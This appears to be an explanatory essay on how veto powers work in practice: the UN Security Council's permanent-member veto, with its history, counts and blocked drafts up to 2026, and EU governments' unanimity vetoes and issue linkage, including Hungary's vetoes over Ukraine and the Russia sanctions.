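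The evidence about joining is good because it includes what Soviet and American leaders said while they were deciding. The evidence about staying is weaker. The League's great powers also had vetoes, yet Germany and Italy left even though either could have blocked most Council decisions. Japan left too, after a condemnation it could not veto. The League's unanimity rule also failed to win over the US Senate, since Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's main objection was to Article 10 of the Covenant, in which members promised to defend one another's territory.

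A veto alone does not hold an organisation together. The UN Charter also left out any automatic promise like Article 10 of the League Covenant. The League had been able to expel the Soviet Union, but a permanent member of the Security Council can veto its own expulsion from the UN, because expulsion requires the Council's recommendation. The five permanent members also had far more reason to be satisfied with the world of 1945 than Germany, Italy or Japan had with the world of the 1930s. Comparing two organisations cannot show how much each difference mattered.

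The veto has more clearly protected the five from the Council itself. The Council has never ordered sanctions or military action against a permanent member, and under Article 27 any permanent member can block such measures. This is the protection Churchill and Stettinius promised Stalin. It is less clear that, without the veto, the other members would often have voted for such measures or obeyed them.

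### Korea, 1950

For seven months in 1950 the Security Council met without the Soviet Union, one of its veto holders. The Soviets had begun a boycott in January because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat after losing the mainland to the Communists. They were still absent when North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded the South on 25 June.

The Council called on the North to withdraw the same day. On 27 June it recommended that members help the South repel the attack. That resolution received seven votes, the minimum required. On 7 July the Council asked members to put the forces they sent under American command. The Soviet government called the resolutions illegal because they lacked its concurring vote, but the Council treated the Soviet absence like an abstention. Soviet delegates returned in August and began using their veto again.

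If the Soviets had been present in June, they could have vetoed all three resolutions. The boycott shows that the veto matters in practice and that a holder loses it by staying away. Moscow seems to have drawn that conclusion, which explains why permanent members stay in the UN more simply than any attachment to the institution does.

The Korean case is weaker evidence of whether the Soviet Union itself needed protection, because the Council acted against its ally and not against Soviet territory. A veto might not have protected North Korea either, since Truman committed American air and naval forces before the Council voted on 27 June. But it would have denied the operation the UN's authority, and perhaps some of the troops that other countries sent.

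According to a New Zealand report in the National Library of New Zealand, Connally argued in an early UN debate that overriding permanent members who were set on resisting "would mean war, not peace". The episode also tests that claim, since the Council acted against Soviet interests and no general war followed between the United States and the Soviet Union. Connally could have answered that a decision against the Soviet Union itself would have ended differently. Communist China, which had no seat at the time and so no veto, did enter the Korean War that autumn and fought the UN forces for nearly three years.

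### Has the veto prevented war between great powers?

Defenders of the veto say it helps prevent conflict as well as keeping the five permanent members in the UN. Security Council Report describes it as a "safety valve" that lets permanent members restrain one another from what they see as overreach before it leads to conflict. Without the veto, a majority might authorise force against a great power that was certain to resist.

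The danger in this argument is real, but states can also start a great-power war without asking the Council. Churchill told Stalin at Yalta that the UN would not eliminate disputes between the powers and that diplomacy would still have to settle them. The danger also turned out smaller than the founders expected, because members never concluded the planned agreements to place armed forces at the Council's disposal. The Council could still authorise a coalition of willing states, as it did in Korea, but those states would have to choose to fight a great power.

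By then they would also have to fear nuclear weapons. Thomas Weiss and Giovanna Küle, whom James quotes, observe that going to war against a major power makes little sense "if the result is World War III". This reason for restraint would exist even without the veto in Article 27.

The timing makes the two explanations very hard to separate. The United States tested its first atomic bomb three weeks after the Charter was signed, the Soviet Union followed in 1949, and by 1964 Britain, France and Communist China had tested theirs. For only about four years, then, were the United States and the Soviet Union rivals with vetoes but no mutual nuclear deterrence, and both were recovering from a world war at the time. Communist China went to war with the UN forces in 1950, but it had neither a veto nor a bomb then, so that war cannot show which of the two would have prevented it.

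North Korea is a rough comparison because it has nuclear weapons without a veto. The Council has repeatedly imposed sanctions on it since 2006, but no state has invaded it. This suggests that nuclear weapons deter attack, while a veto prevents sanctions. The evidence is weak, because this is a single case and North Korea's powerful neighbours have their own reasons to avoid a war. It is still consistent with Article 27, which lets a permanent member stop the Council from acting but gives it no means of stopping an invasion.

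### Allies and everyone else

The founders justified the veto by the great powers' own burdens and interests, but those powers have often used it to protect their friends. The United States has used it most often to block decisions it thought would harm Israel, Russia has used it to shield the Syrian government, and Britain, France and the United States used it to protect South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet Union defended this practice early on. According to a UN record, an Australian delegate complained that the Soviet representative had openly described the veto as a defence for the minority, contrary to the assurances given at San Francisco.

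A defender of the veto could reply that great powers are more likely to go to war over an ally than over a direct attack on one another, so a veto that covers allies may also keep the peace. Korea partly supports this. But the defender is then arguing for a rule that lets a powerful state decide which of its friends the Council may restrain, which is harder to justify than a rule that protects a state from domination by a coalition.

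The other 188 UN members have no comparable protection. They must carry out the Council's binding decisions, and the Council can impose sanctions on any of them if nine of its members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes. A friendly permanent member may veto the sanctions, but its willingness depends on its interests and can change with its government.

States without a veto are in the worst position when the threat comes from a permanent member. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the attack. Norway told the Council that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter.

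## What has the Security Council veto blocked?

By the end of 2025, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments, according to Security Council Report. Vetoes outnumber drafts because two or three members sometimes veto the same text. In 2026, vetoes defeated at least three more drafts. China and Russia blocked one on the Strait of Hormuz on 7 April and one on a panel monitoring sanctions against Iran on 17 September, and Russia alone blocked the American draft on Western Sahara on 30 October. That brings the total to at least 325 vetoes on 267 drafts.

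Other published totals differ slightly. Security Council Report takes its figures from SCProcedure, a website run by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a guide to the Council's procedure. The site's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) also gives 320 vetoes, but it already includes the two on the Strait of Hormuz. It leaves out two vetoes on the choice of a Secretary-General, cast in private in 1953 and 1996. The official records of those meetings do not identify who voted against, though the Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged the vetoes. Without these two, the total after 30 October is 323.

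The table divides those 323 by country and period. It combines the vote-by-vote list in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) with the votes of 2026. The last column includes the two private votes.

| Period | Soviet Union/Russia | United States | Britain | China | France | Drafts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–65 | 101 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 107 |
| 1966–89 | 13 | 67 | 27 | 2 | 14 | 86 |
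| 1990–2014 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| 2015–25 | 30 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 41 |
| 2026, to 30 October | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 158 | 94 | 30 | 23 | 18 | 267 |

### Who blocked what

Half of the Soviet vetoes before 1966, 51 out of 101, blocked applications to join the UN. (Security Council Report gives 37 out of 96 for the whole Cold War, which does not match the list it cites.) The Soviet Union vetoed Italy's application six times. On 13 December 1955 it cast 15 vetoes in one meeting, thirteen against applicants and two against Chinese amendments. At the same meeting, Taiwan's Nationalist government, which still held China's seat, vetoed the application of Mongolia, a Soviet ally. The next day the UN admitted twelve of the thirteen, all but Japan, after the Soviet Union agreed to let them in if four of its allies, which Western governments had been keeping out, were admitted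 too. The Soviet vetoes had delayed some of the twelve for years.

Western governments could keep the Soviet Union's allies out without vetoes because they and their friends held most of the Council's seats and could defeat an application by not voting for it. This majority is largely why the United States cast no veto until March 1970. By then decolonisation had brought dozens of new states into the UN, and the United States could no longer count on a majority. More than half of its 94 vetoes have concerned Israel, the Palestinians or Lebanon, and they often blocked resolutions that all fourteen other members voted for.

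Britain and France cast many of their vetoes on drafts about southern Africa. Together with the United States, they vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa, and they argued that punishing it could delay the end of apartheid. Britain also vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia, its rebel colony, twice with American support.

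Neither Britain nor France has cast a veto since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama. Both still have a use for the power, but when a draft displeases all three Western permanent members, one American veto is enough to defeat it and the other two can abstain. Britain has abstained in this way several times on Gaza.

The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. Much of the increase since then came from drafts on Syria. Russia has vetoed 18 of these since the civil war began in 2011, and China joined it on ten. Since 2007 China has cast vetoes only alongside Russia, though it often abstains when Russia vetoes alone. In 2024 vetoes defeated seven drafts, the most since 1986.

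### Ukraine, Gaza and the Strait of Hormuz

On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 30 September that year, Russia vetoed a draft condemning the referendums it had organised in Ukrainian regions. Ten members voted in favour and four abstained.

By the third anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States and the Council's European members no longer agreed on how the Council should respond. The United States proposed a resolution calling for a swift end to the war, and the European members tried to amend it. On 24 February 2025, Russia vetoed two of their amendments. One would have reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity and received nine votes, while the other called for a just peace in line with the UN Charter and received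 eleven. The United States abstained on both. The resolution then passed without either amendment. Britain and France could have vetoed it but abstained.

The United States vetoed draft resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza on 20 February and 20 November 2024 and on 4 June and 18 September 2025. The first had thirteen votes in favour, with Britain abstaining, and the other three had fourteen each. In April 2024 the United States also vetoed Palestine's admission to the UN, casting the only vote against, with twelve in favour and two abstentions. Russia and China vetoed an American draft on Gaza in March 2024, and Algeria also voted against it.

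The Hormuz veto came during the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against several Gulf states and against shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 6 March, Bahrain circulated a draft resolution on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, condemning Iran's attacks on them and its threats to shipping. China and Russia called the text unbalanced, but Bahrain made only minor edits. Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) records that the Council adopted the resolution on 11 March by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

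Bahrain's next draft, on 7 April, demanded that Iran stop attacking ships and encouraged other states to coordinate defensive escorts for them. It got eleven votes, but China and Russia vetoed it, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. According to UN News' *Security Council*, the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the draft did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. The March resolution had not mentioned them either, so the omission cannot fully explain the vetoes. The reference to escorts may have made the difference, since Iran's ambassador said the text would give legal cover for further attacks on his country.

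### Drafts that failed without a veto

A permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed. On 11 March the Council also voted on a Russian draft about the war, which urged all sides to stop fighting and named none of them. China, Russia, Pakistan and Somalia voted for it, Latvia and the United States voted against it, and nine members abstained. Dawn's headline the next day, *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* (2026), was wrong because the draft was five votes short and would have failed even if the United States had abstained.

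Some reports made the same mistake about Western Sahara in October. allAfrica's *UN Confirms Start of Process to Wind Up Western Sahara Mission* (2026), a reprint of a Radio France Internationale story, states that Russia and the United States vetoed each other's drafts, when in fact only Russia cast a veto.

Mistaking a failed draft for a vetoed one affects who gets the blame, because a veto blocks a draft that a majority supports, and a draft with three or four supporters would have failed anyway. But counting vetoes misses the power of a state that can persuade others to abstain. The United States did not need to veto either Russian draft, and the Western majority of the 1940s and 1950s kept Soviet allies out of the UN in the same way, by denying them the votes.

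### The pocket veto

Permanent members can often block a proposal before it reaches a vote by threatening to veto it. Such a threat, called a pocket veto, can also weaken the proposal. Security Council Report believes that pocket vetoes prevented meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation because NATO members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it.

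Nobody knows how many pocket vetoes there have been, in which the expectation of a veto keeps a draft from a vote. A draft normally becomes an official Council document only when its sponsors think it will pass, so most abandoned drafts leave no public record. Diplomats sometimes describe an explicit threat afterwards, but a permanent member doesn't need to make one if everybody already knows its position. It is also hard to tell whether sponsors softened a text to avoid a veto or to win over an elected member whose vote they needed.

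The published veto totals therefore cover only the cases where sponsors forced a vote. Sponsors may misjudge the opposition, but often they know they will lose and want the permanent member to block the draft in public. More vetoes could mean that the permanent members are blocking more proposals, or that other states are more willing to embarrass them. The rise since 2015 probably reflects both. Security Council Report suggests that a research institute should record veto threats systematically. This would help separate the two explanations, but it would depend on diplomats talking openly about private negotiations.

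Even this wider definition excludes some deadlocks. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Council still had not agreed on who would chair its committees that year. The Council normally chooses chairs by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can delay the decision, and no veto count includes the delay.

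### What happens when a mandate expires

Vetoes have ended arrangements that every permanent member once accepted, in Western Sahara and elsewhere. The Council sets up many missions and expert panels for a fixed period, often a year, and a single veto can close them when that period ends.

| Date | Veto by | What the draft would have continued | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | China | Peacekeepers in North Macedonia | 13 | Mission ended |
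| June 2002 | United States | UN mission in Bosnia | 13 | Mission continued after a concession |
| June 2009 | Russia | UN observers in Georgia | 10 | Mission ended |
| July 2023 | Russia | Aid deliveries into Syria without its government's consent | 13 | Authority lapsed |
| August 2023 | Russia | Sanctions on Mali and the panel monitoring them | 13 | Both ended |
| March 2024 | Russia | Panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea | 13 | Panel ended, sanctions stayed |
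| September 2026 | China and Russia | Panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | 11 | Panel lost its mandate, sanctions stayed |
| October 2026 | Russia | Peacekeepers in Western Sahara | 11 | Mission ended |

The Iranian case shows how much end dates matter. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Council had lifted its sanctions but kept a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. Lederer (2026) explains in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* that Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. The restored sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitors them needed a new mandate by 26 September 2026.

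The United States proposed extending the UN panel that monitors sanctions on Iran for another year. Eleven members voted for the proposal, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia argued the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired in October 2025 and the Council no longer had a legal basis for discussing the matter. By Russia's argument, the sanctions are invalid too. But a vote to lift them would need American, British and French consent, so Russia and China could remove only the panel. States still have to freeze Iranian assets and stop arms sales, but no UN panel checks whether they do.

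In 2025, Russia let the mission in Western Sahara continue by abstaining on its renewal. Eleven members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan also abstained (United Nations, 2025). Algeria, which backs the Polisario Front, did not take part. The 2025 resolution treated Moroccan autonomy as a basis for negotiations, while the American draft of October 2026 called it the only feasible solution.

The UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara stopped work on 1 November, after Russia's veto. ABC News' *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026) reports that the mission was authorised to have 534 personnel and had a yearly budget of more than $62 million. A smaller team began sending people and equipment home, and the UN Secretary-General warned that fighting could escalate. Morocco's royal palace welcomed the mission's end because it saw the mission as a way of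 internationalising the dispute.

The Polisario Front had thanked Russia for the veto, but it called the loss of the mission unacceptable. The Front avoided a resolution endorsing Moroccan sovereignty but lost the peacekeepers six months earlier than it would have under the American draft. Other Council members share responsibility with Russia, because most of them abstained on the Russian draft to extend the mission. Each side was willing to let the mission lapse rather than accept the other's text, and the yearly renewal gave them the chance to do so.

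A fixed end date gives the most leverage to whichever permanent member cares least about the mission. If the others badly want to extend it, they have to offer concessions before the deadline.

### How much inaction did vetoes cause?

Every veto on the list stopped a draft that had enough votes to pass, but those drafts would not necessarily have changed events. That depends largely on whether the draft did something only the Council can do.

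The veto's effect is clearest in admission to the UN. A country cannot join without the Council's recommendation, so the American veto of April 2024 is the direct reason Palestine did not become a member that year. Vetoes were also decisive for the expired mandates, apart from Western Sahara, where the second draft complicates the matter. They were decisive for the vetoed sanctions on South Africa too, in that no other body could have bound every UN member to apply them. It is much harder to say how far governments would have obeyed, or whether apartheid would have ended sooner.

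Vetoes of demands and condemnations probably mattered less. None of the vetoed texts on Ukraine in 2022 and 2025 provided for sanctions or military force. A partial test came in March 2024, when the United States abstained and let the Council demand a ceasefire in Gaza for the rest of Ramadan, but the fighting continued. The strait of Hormuz was still largely closed in April 2026, four weeks after the Council condemned Iran's threats to shipping. States did not need the Council's encouragement to escort ships there. The vetoed demands might have added some diplomatic pressure, particularly on Israel if the United States had voted for them, but American support for a ceasefire would have mattered even without a resolution.

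Syria is the hardest case to judge. Security Council Report says that disagreement among the permanent members blocked effective action there for well over a decade, and the war had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015. Some of the vetoed drafts would have had concrete effects. One, which received thirteen votes in May 2014, would have referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, which could not otherwise take up the case because Syria was not a member. But no vetoed draft would have authorised an invasion or a bombing campaign. Governments may have left force out because they expected Russia to veto it or because they did not want to fight, and the voting record does not show which.

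Rwanda fits Security Council Report's list of pocket vetoes less well. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide, the Council voted unanimously to cut its peacekeeping force there. A veto threat may have influenced the negotiations, but the main obstacle was that few governments were willing to send troops, even when the Council later decided to expand the force. Removing the veto would not have changed that.

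Russia defends the veto by arguing that it makes members look for a compromise. Its representative told the General Assembly in July 2022 that vetoes rarely reflect disagreements of principle and are often "the consequence of a tactical struggle in the Council". On this account, a sponsor who forces a vote on a text that a permanent member has already rejected is trying to make an opponent look bad, and should have kept negotiating.

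In several cases, the Council agreed on a different measure soon after a veto. On 31 October 1977 Britain, France and the United States vetoed three drafts on South Africa, and four days later the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a renewal of cross-border aid to Syria that thirteen members supported, and within days the Council agreed on a shorter one. Denmark thought that joint pressure from the ten elected members had helped. In 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the Bosnia mission because it wanted to protect its peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court. The veto led to a deal within two weeks, in which the Council granted a one-year exemption and the mission continued.

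In each of these cases, the permanent member could accept some version of the decision, and the others wanted the decision enough to make concessions to get that member's consent. The Bosnian deal was also an example of linkage, since the concession had little to do with Bosnia. Where either condition is missing, a veto gives members no reason to compromise. A year after the Syrian aid agreement, Russia vetoed another renewal that had thirteen votes in favour, and this time the Council's authorisation lapsed. All the elected members had supported that draft too.

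## How do EU governments use their veto?

EU governments also use the kind of linkage the United States used over Bosnia in 2002, withholding consent on one subject to get something they want on another. Because the 27 governments meet constantly and decide on law, money and foreign policy together, a government can usually name something it wants in return.

### Where governments kept unanimity

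Five subjects account for most of the disputes, though unanimity also covers a few others, such as social security and family law.

| Subject | What one government can block |
|---|---|
| Foreign policy and sanctions | Joint statements, new sanctions and the renewal of old ones |
| Tax | Common tax rules, such as a minimum rate for companies |
| Enlargement | Each formal step in a candidate's talks, and its admission |
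| Long-term budget | The seven-year spending ceilings and any change to them |
| Treaty change | New powers for the EU and changes to the voting rules themselves |

Treaty changes and the admission of new members alter the EU itself. Each member state must also ratify them at home, so every state would have a veto even if ministers voted by majority. Taxes and the long-term budget determine what governments take from their voters and pay to one another, and few national parliaments want a majority of other governments to decide that.

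Governments set up the common foreign policy in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 as cooperation among themselves, with a small role for the Commission. The EU's court can hear challenges from people on a sanctions list, but it has almost no power over the rest of foreign policy. This arrangement fits Maggi and Morelli's model, in which unanimity is the best rule when nobody can make outvoted members comply. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban is gone. Now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026) adds that governments wrote these rules in the optimism after the Cold War, when they expected to want much the same things.

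### From the Luxembourg compromise to majority voting

The Treaty of Rome, which six states signed in 1957 to create the European Economic Community, scheduled a switch from unanimous to majority voting in January 1966 on farm policy, trade and several other subjects. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected to this and to plans to give the Community its own revenue. French ministers stopped attending the Council in July 1965.

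The six governments ended the boycott in Luxembourg in January 1966. They agreed that whenever a majority decision touched a member's very important interests, they would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that in such cases the talks had to continue until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, and their joint text with France recorded that the six differed over what to do if talks failed. The Luxembourg compromise never had legal force, but for nearly twenty years ministers mostly behaved as though each government had a veto.

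In May 1982 Britain invoked the Luxembourg compromise to block that year's farm prices. It had no serious objection to the prices but refused to approve them until the others reduced its contribution to the budget. The Belgian chair called a vote anyway, and the prices passed without British support. France, which had originally demanded the compromise, denied that it protected a government with no important interest in the prices. Critics of linkage still distinguish between an interest in the measure being blocked and an interest in something else. In 1982 a majority could enforce that distinction because the treaty already allowed a vote.

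Governments gave up more of the veto when it blocked something they wanted. Twelve governments were unlikely to agree unanimously on hundreds of product standards, so the Single European Act, signed in 1986, let them pass most rules for the single market by qualified majority voting (QMV). Tax rules still required unanimity. Later treaties, up to the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, extended QMV to most other legislation, including migration and much of the cooperation against crime.

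The EU treaty contains a later version of the Luxembourg compromise for foreign policy. It allows majority votes on foreign policy in a few cases, but a government can stop one by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy", as Johannes Schäffer points out in Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025).

### The case for the veto

Under qualified majority voting (QMV), the EU's fifteen largest members, which have more than nine tenths of its population, could outvote the twelve smallest. Ireland, Finland, Malta and the Baltic states are among those twelve. Losing a vote on a product standard would, at worst, leave them with an inconvenient rule, but on foreign policy or tax, a majority could spend a neutral country's money on another country's war or abolish the tax rate that attracted foreign companies there.

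Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, argued for years that unanimity was one of the last guarantees of small states' sovereignty against large states that would impose their foreign policy by majority vote (Népszava, *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa*, 2026). Népszava, a Hungarian newspaper, criticizes veto threats but accepts that the argument has weight, because security decisions can directly affect a country's strategic and economic interests. The treaties also support the argument. Euronews (2026) cites Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires unanimity in foreign policy, and Article 4(2), which obliges the EU to respect national identities.

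The veto can protect members that a decision would cost far more than others, as the oil embargo of 2022 shows. According to Schäffer, Slovakia and the Czech Republic wanted longer to adjust, Bulgaria wanted exemptions, and Greece, Malta and Cyprus worried about their shipping companies. Under majority voting, the other governments could have ignored several of these members, but because the embargo needed unanimous support, they had to take those costs into account.

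Defenders of unanimity also say that a common position lasts longer when every government has agreed to it. The sanctions on Russia date from 2014 and have survived every renewal since. National customs officers and banking supervisors have to enforce them, and an outvoted government might not try very hard. The enforcement argument is stronger than the one about durability, since a qualified majority could have renewed the same sanctions more easily.

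The main reply is that a veto also gives each state power over all the others. If Malta blocks a sanction, the other 26 governments cannot impose it through the EU either. Human Rights Watch notes that a foreign power therefore has to persuade only one government in 27, and argues that China has long counted on its investments in central and eastern Europe to do this. In 2022 Hungary prevented the EU from leading a UN resolution to monitor human rights in Russia. The other 26 members presented the resolution themselves, but they could not have imposed EU sanctions that way.

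A right to stay out would protect neutrality without giving one state a veto. It would work less well for trade sanctions, because goods move freely inside the EU and embargoed goods could pass through a member that stayed out. Small states also need common policies more than large ones do, since Estonia cannot do much to Russia by itself. They have to choose between the risk of being outvoted and the risk that another state will block a policy they depend on.

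### How linkage works

Sanctions on Russia gave governments regular opportunities to bargain. The treaties provide for a unanimous decision on the general approach, then a regulation, adopted by qualified majority, that contains the measures themselves. Schäffer explains that in practice ministers put nearly all the detail into the unanimous decision and adopt both texts at the same session, so one government can hold up any name or product on the list.

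The decisions also had end dates. Until 2026 the economic sanctions expired every January and July, and the lists of people and companies every March and September. As with UN mandates, these deadlines gave the most leverage to the government that cared least. If 26 governments badly want to keep the sanctions and one does not, it can demand something else in return for its vote before each six-month deadline, and the others will make any concession they prefer to losing the sanctions.

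EU law did not require this arrangement. Schäffer notes that the Council's own guidelines do not make expiry dates standard and that some sanctions on Iran had none. He concludes that plain expiry dates "simply ensure veto continuity". A defender of expiry dates could answer that they also make governments reconsider measures that were never meant to be permanent.

The September 2025 renewal of the EU's Russia sanctions went almost to the deadline because Hungary and Slovakia wanted names removed from the list. Kyiv Independent's *EU renews Russia sanctions despite pushback from Hungary, Slovakia* reports that no one was removed for political reasons that time, though Hungary had got three people off the list earlier in the year. Other governments have also withheld their consent to win concessions. In 2020 Cyprus blocked sanctions on Belarus to get tougher measures against Turkey.

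Governments seldom admit that they are using a veto to win concessions on another issue. Patrick Müller, a professor of European studies in Vienna, told Kiorri that Hungary tried to "veil this link" so that others could not easily prove it. The treaties contain no test for distinguishing a veto that defends a real national interest from one used as leverage, and governments describe both as a defence of sovereignty.

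Majority voting on some decisions can even encourage governments to link them to decisions they can still veto. In June 2023 Hungary and Poland lost a vote on migration law and then refused to approve a summit text on migration, which needed everyone's agreement. In June 2025 Slovakia held up a package of sanctions on Russia because it wanted concessions on a plan to end Russian gas imports, a plan it could not veto.

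### The summit of December 2023

In December 2023 EU leaders had to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had promised to block them. The Commission was withholding money from Hungary over rule-of-law concerns. On 13 December, the day before the summit, it released about €10 billion, saying that Hungary had reformed its courts.

At the summit the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, suggested that Orbán leave the room for a coffee. After he left, the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks. They could do so because the European Council, in which the heads of government meet, decides by consensus, and nobody present objected. Orbán stayed away to avoid using his veto, whereas the Soviet Union had lost its veto over Korea by staying away in 1950. He could tell Hungarian voters that he had taken no part in the decision, and he kept his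 veto over every later step of the talks.

Many observers concluded that the money had bought his absence. The timing suggests this, though the Commission denied it. *Vetoes from illiberal member states threaten the EU* (Karjalainen and Müller, 2025) instead uses the episode as an example of what coordinated pressure from important governments can achieve. Both explanations may be partly right.

Later that night Orbán vetoed €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, so if the money was a payment, it was for only one decision. After weeks of pressure, he accepted the aid on 1 February 2024 in return for little more than a yearly debate on how Ukraine was using it. This second veto supports Karjalainen and Müller's argument better than the coffee break does.

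### The €90 billion loan

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. The EU would borrow the money against unused room in its budget, and Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would bear none of the cost. A few days before the summit, the EU had changed its freeze on Russian state assets so that it no longer needed renewal every six months. It used an emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority, so Hungary, which opposed the change, could not block it. IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* suggested that the summit might begin to end unanimity in foreign policy.

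The prediction proved wrong after about two months. A Russian attack in January had damaged the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil across Ukraine to Hungary. In February, as the EU prepared the legal texts for the loan, Hungary refused to approve them until the oil was flowing again and Ukraine guaranteed that it would continue. It held up a new package of sanctions for the same reason. On 19 March, Orbán maintained his veto at a summit. He faced an election on 12 April and was campaigning against Ukraine and Brussels.

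Governments often threaten vetoes, and Lucas Schramm, in Verfassungsblog's *A Deal Is a Deal* (2026), accepts that they may hold out for an exemption or milder wording. But he criticizes Orbán for reopening a settled bargain because of an unrelated dispute, even though the loan cost Hungary nothing. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, told Kiorri that she thought no government had ever before vetoed a decision after agreeing not to.

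A reader, Victor Loxen, objected beneath Schramm's article that connecting unrelated matters is the core business of politics. He has a point, since governments need such trades to compensate a state that would really lose from a decision. But the exemption had already compensated Hungary. The broken promise was also more damaging than the linkage. If a government can withdraw its consent after getting what it asked for, the others have much less reason to make concessions, and unanimity then loses the bargaining that makes it workable.

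### Who vetoes, and how often?

Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, keeps the best-known count of EU vetoes. By March 2026 he had recorded 48 since June 2011, or about three a year. Hungary cast 21 of them and Poland 7, according to Euronews (2026), so two governments cast well over half. No other government cast more than a few. *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes*, which reports an earlier version of the count, attributes 46 vetoes to 15 states, leaving 12 with none.

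One Euronews article says the 21 Hungarian vetoes blocked aid to Ukraine or sanctions on Russia, but Ovádek's total includes vetoes on all subjects, and one of the 21 concerned a statement on Belarus.

Ovádek counts every publicly reported case in which a government blocked, even temporarily, a joint measure that needed unanimity. He gives a veto of a press statement the same weight as a veto of a tax law. He finds that vetoes have become more common, but warns that changes in reporting may explain part of the increase and that the EU now drafts more foreign policy statements that governments can block.

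The true number is probably higher. The German research institute SWP points out that most non-legislative Council votes are not public, so there is no official record to check. Some proposals never reach the agenda because everybody knows they would fail. Greece kept North Macedonia's membership talks off the agenda for more than a decade in a dispute over the country's name. A government can also let another country cast the veto. If Slovakia opposes a measure that it knows Hungary will block, it gets the result it wants without the blame. Hungary's 21 vetoes may therefore include some that other governments quietly welcomed.

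### After Orbán

Orbán's loss to Péter Magyar in the April election had an immediate effect. At the June summit, all 27 leaders agreed on a joint text about Ukraine for the first time since March 2025 (Drachenberg, Papunen and Zamponi, *Outcome of the European Council meeting, 18‑19 June 2026*, 2026). They also extended the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six.

Magyar's government kept the veto, though. On 1 September it blocked the next stage of Ukraine's membership talks for the third time (Népszava, *Blokkolta a Magyar-kormány Ukrajna EU-csatlakozási folyamatának folytatását*, 2026). The government wanted better protection for the Hungarian minority in western Ukraine. In October Ukraine changed its rules on minority languages, and Hungary let half of the remaining talks go ahead. Hungary then refused to open the last two blocks of subjects (Zoria, *Ukraine’s last two EU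 negotiation blocks stay shut*, 2026).

Unlike Orbán's veto of the loan, Hungary's demand on minority rights concerned the decision at hand, because the EU itself requires candidates to protect minorities. Ukraine changed its law in response. But Hungary alone decided how much change was enough, and it could ask for more at the next step.

Later that September, France asked the EU to take the Russian-Uzbek billionaire Alisher Usmanov off the sanctions list before renewing it. European diplomats linked the request to talks on freeing French citizens imprisoned in Azerbaijan. The EU removed Usmanov, and the next day Azerbaijan's president pardoned a Frenchman who was serving ten years for espionage. France did not confirm an exchange and cited national security. Luxembourg then asked the EU to remove Mikhail Fridman, a Russian businessman who was claiming about $16 billion from Luxembourg over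 his frozen assets, and the EU removed him as well.

When a measure is up for renewal, a veto is of little use to the government that most wants to keep it. Latvia strongly opposed removing two oligarchs from the EU's Russia sanctions list, and it had the same veto as France. But using it would have let the sanctions on more than 3,000 people and organisations lapse, the outcome Latvia wanted least. Latvia planned to abstain, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026).

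In exchange for the two names, the other governments got a 36-month renewal, to September 2029. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026) reports that the Irish government, which was chairing the Council, called this a "difficult compromise". The longer term eliminates five deadlines at which a government could have made a new demand. It also reverses the default until 2029, because the sanctions now continue unless all 27 governments agree to change them. A government that wants a name removed has lost most of its leverage, since any other government, such as Latvia's, can veto the removal.

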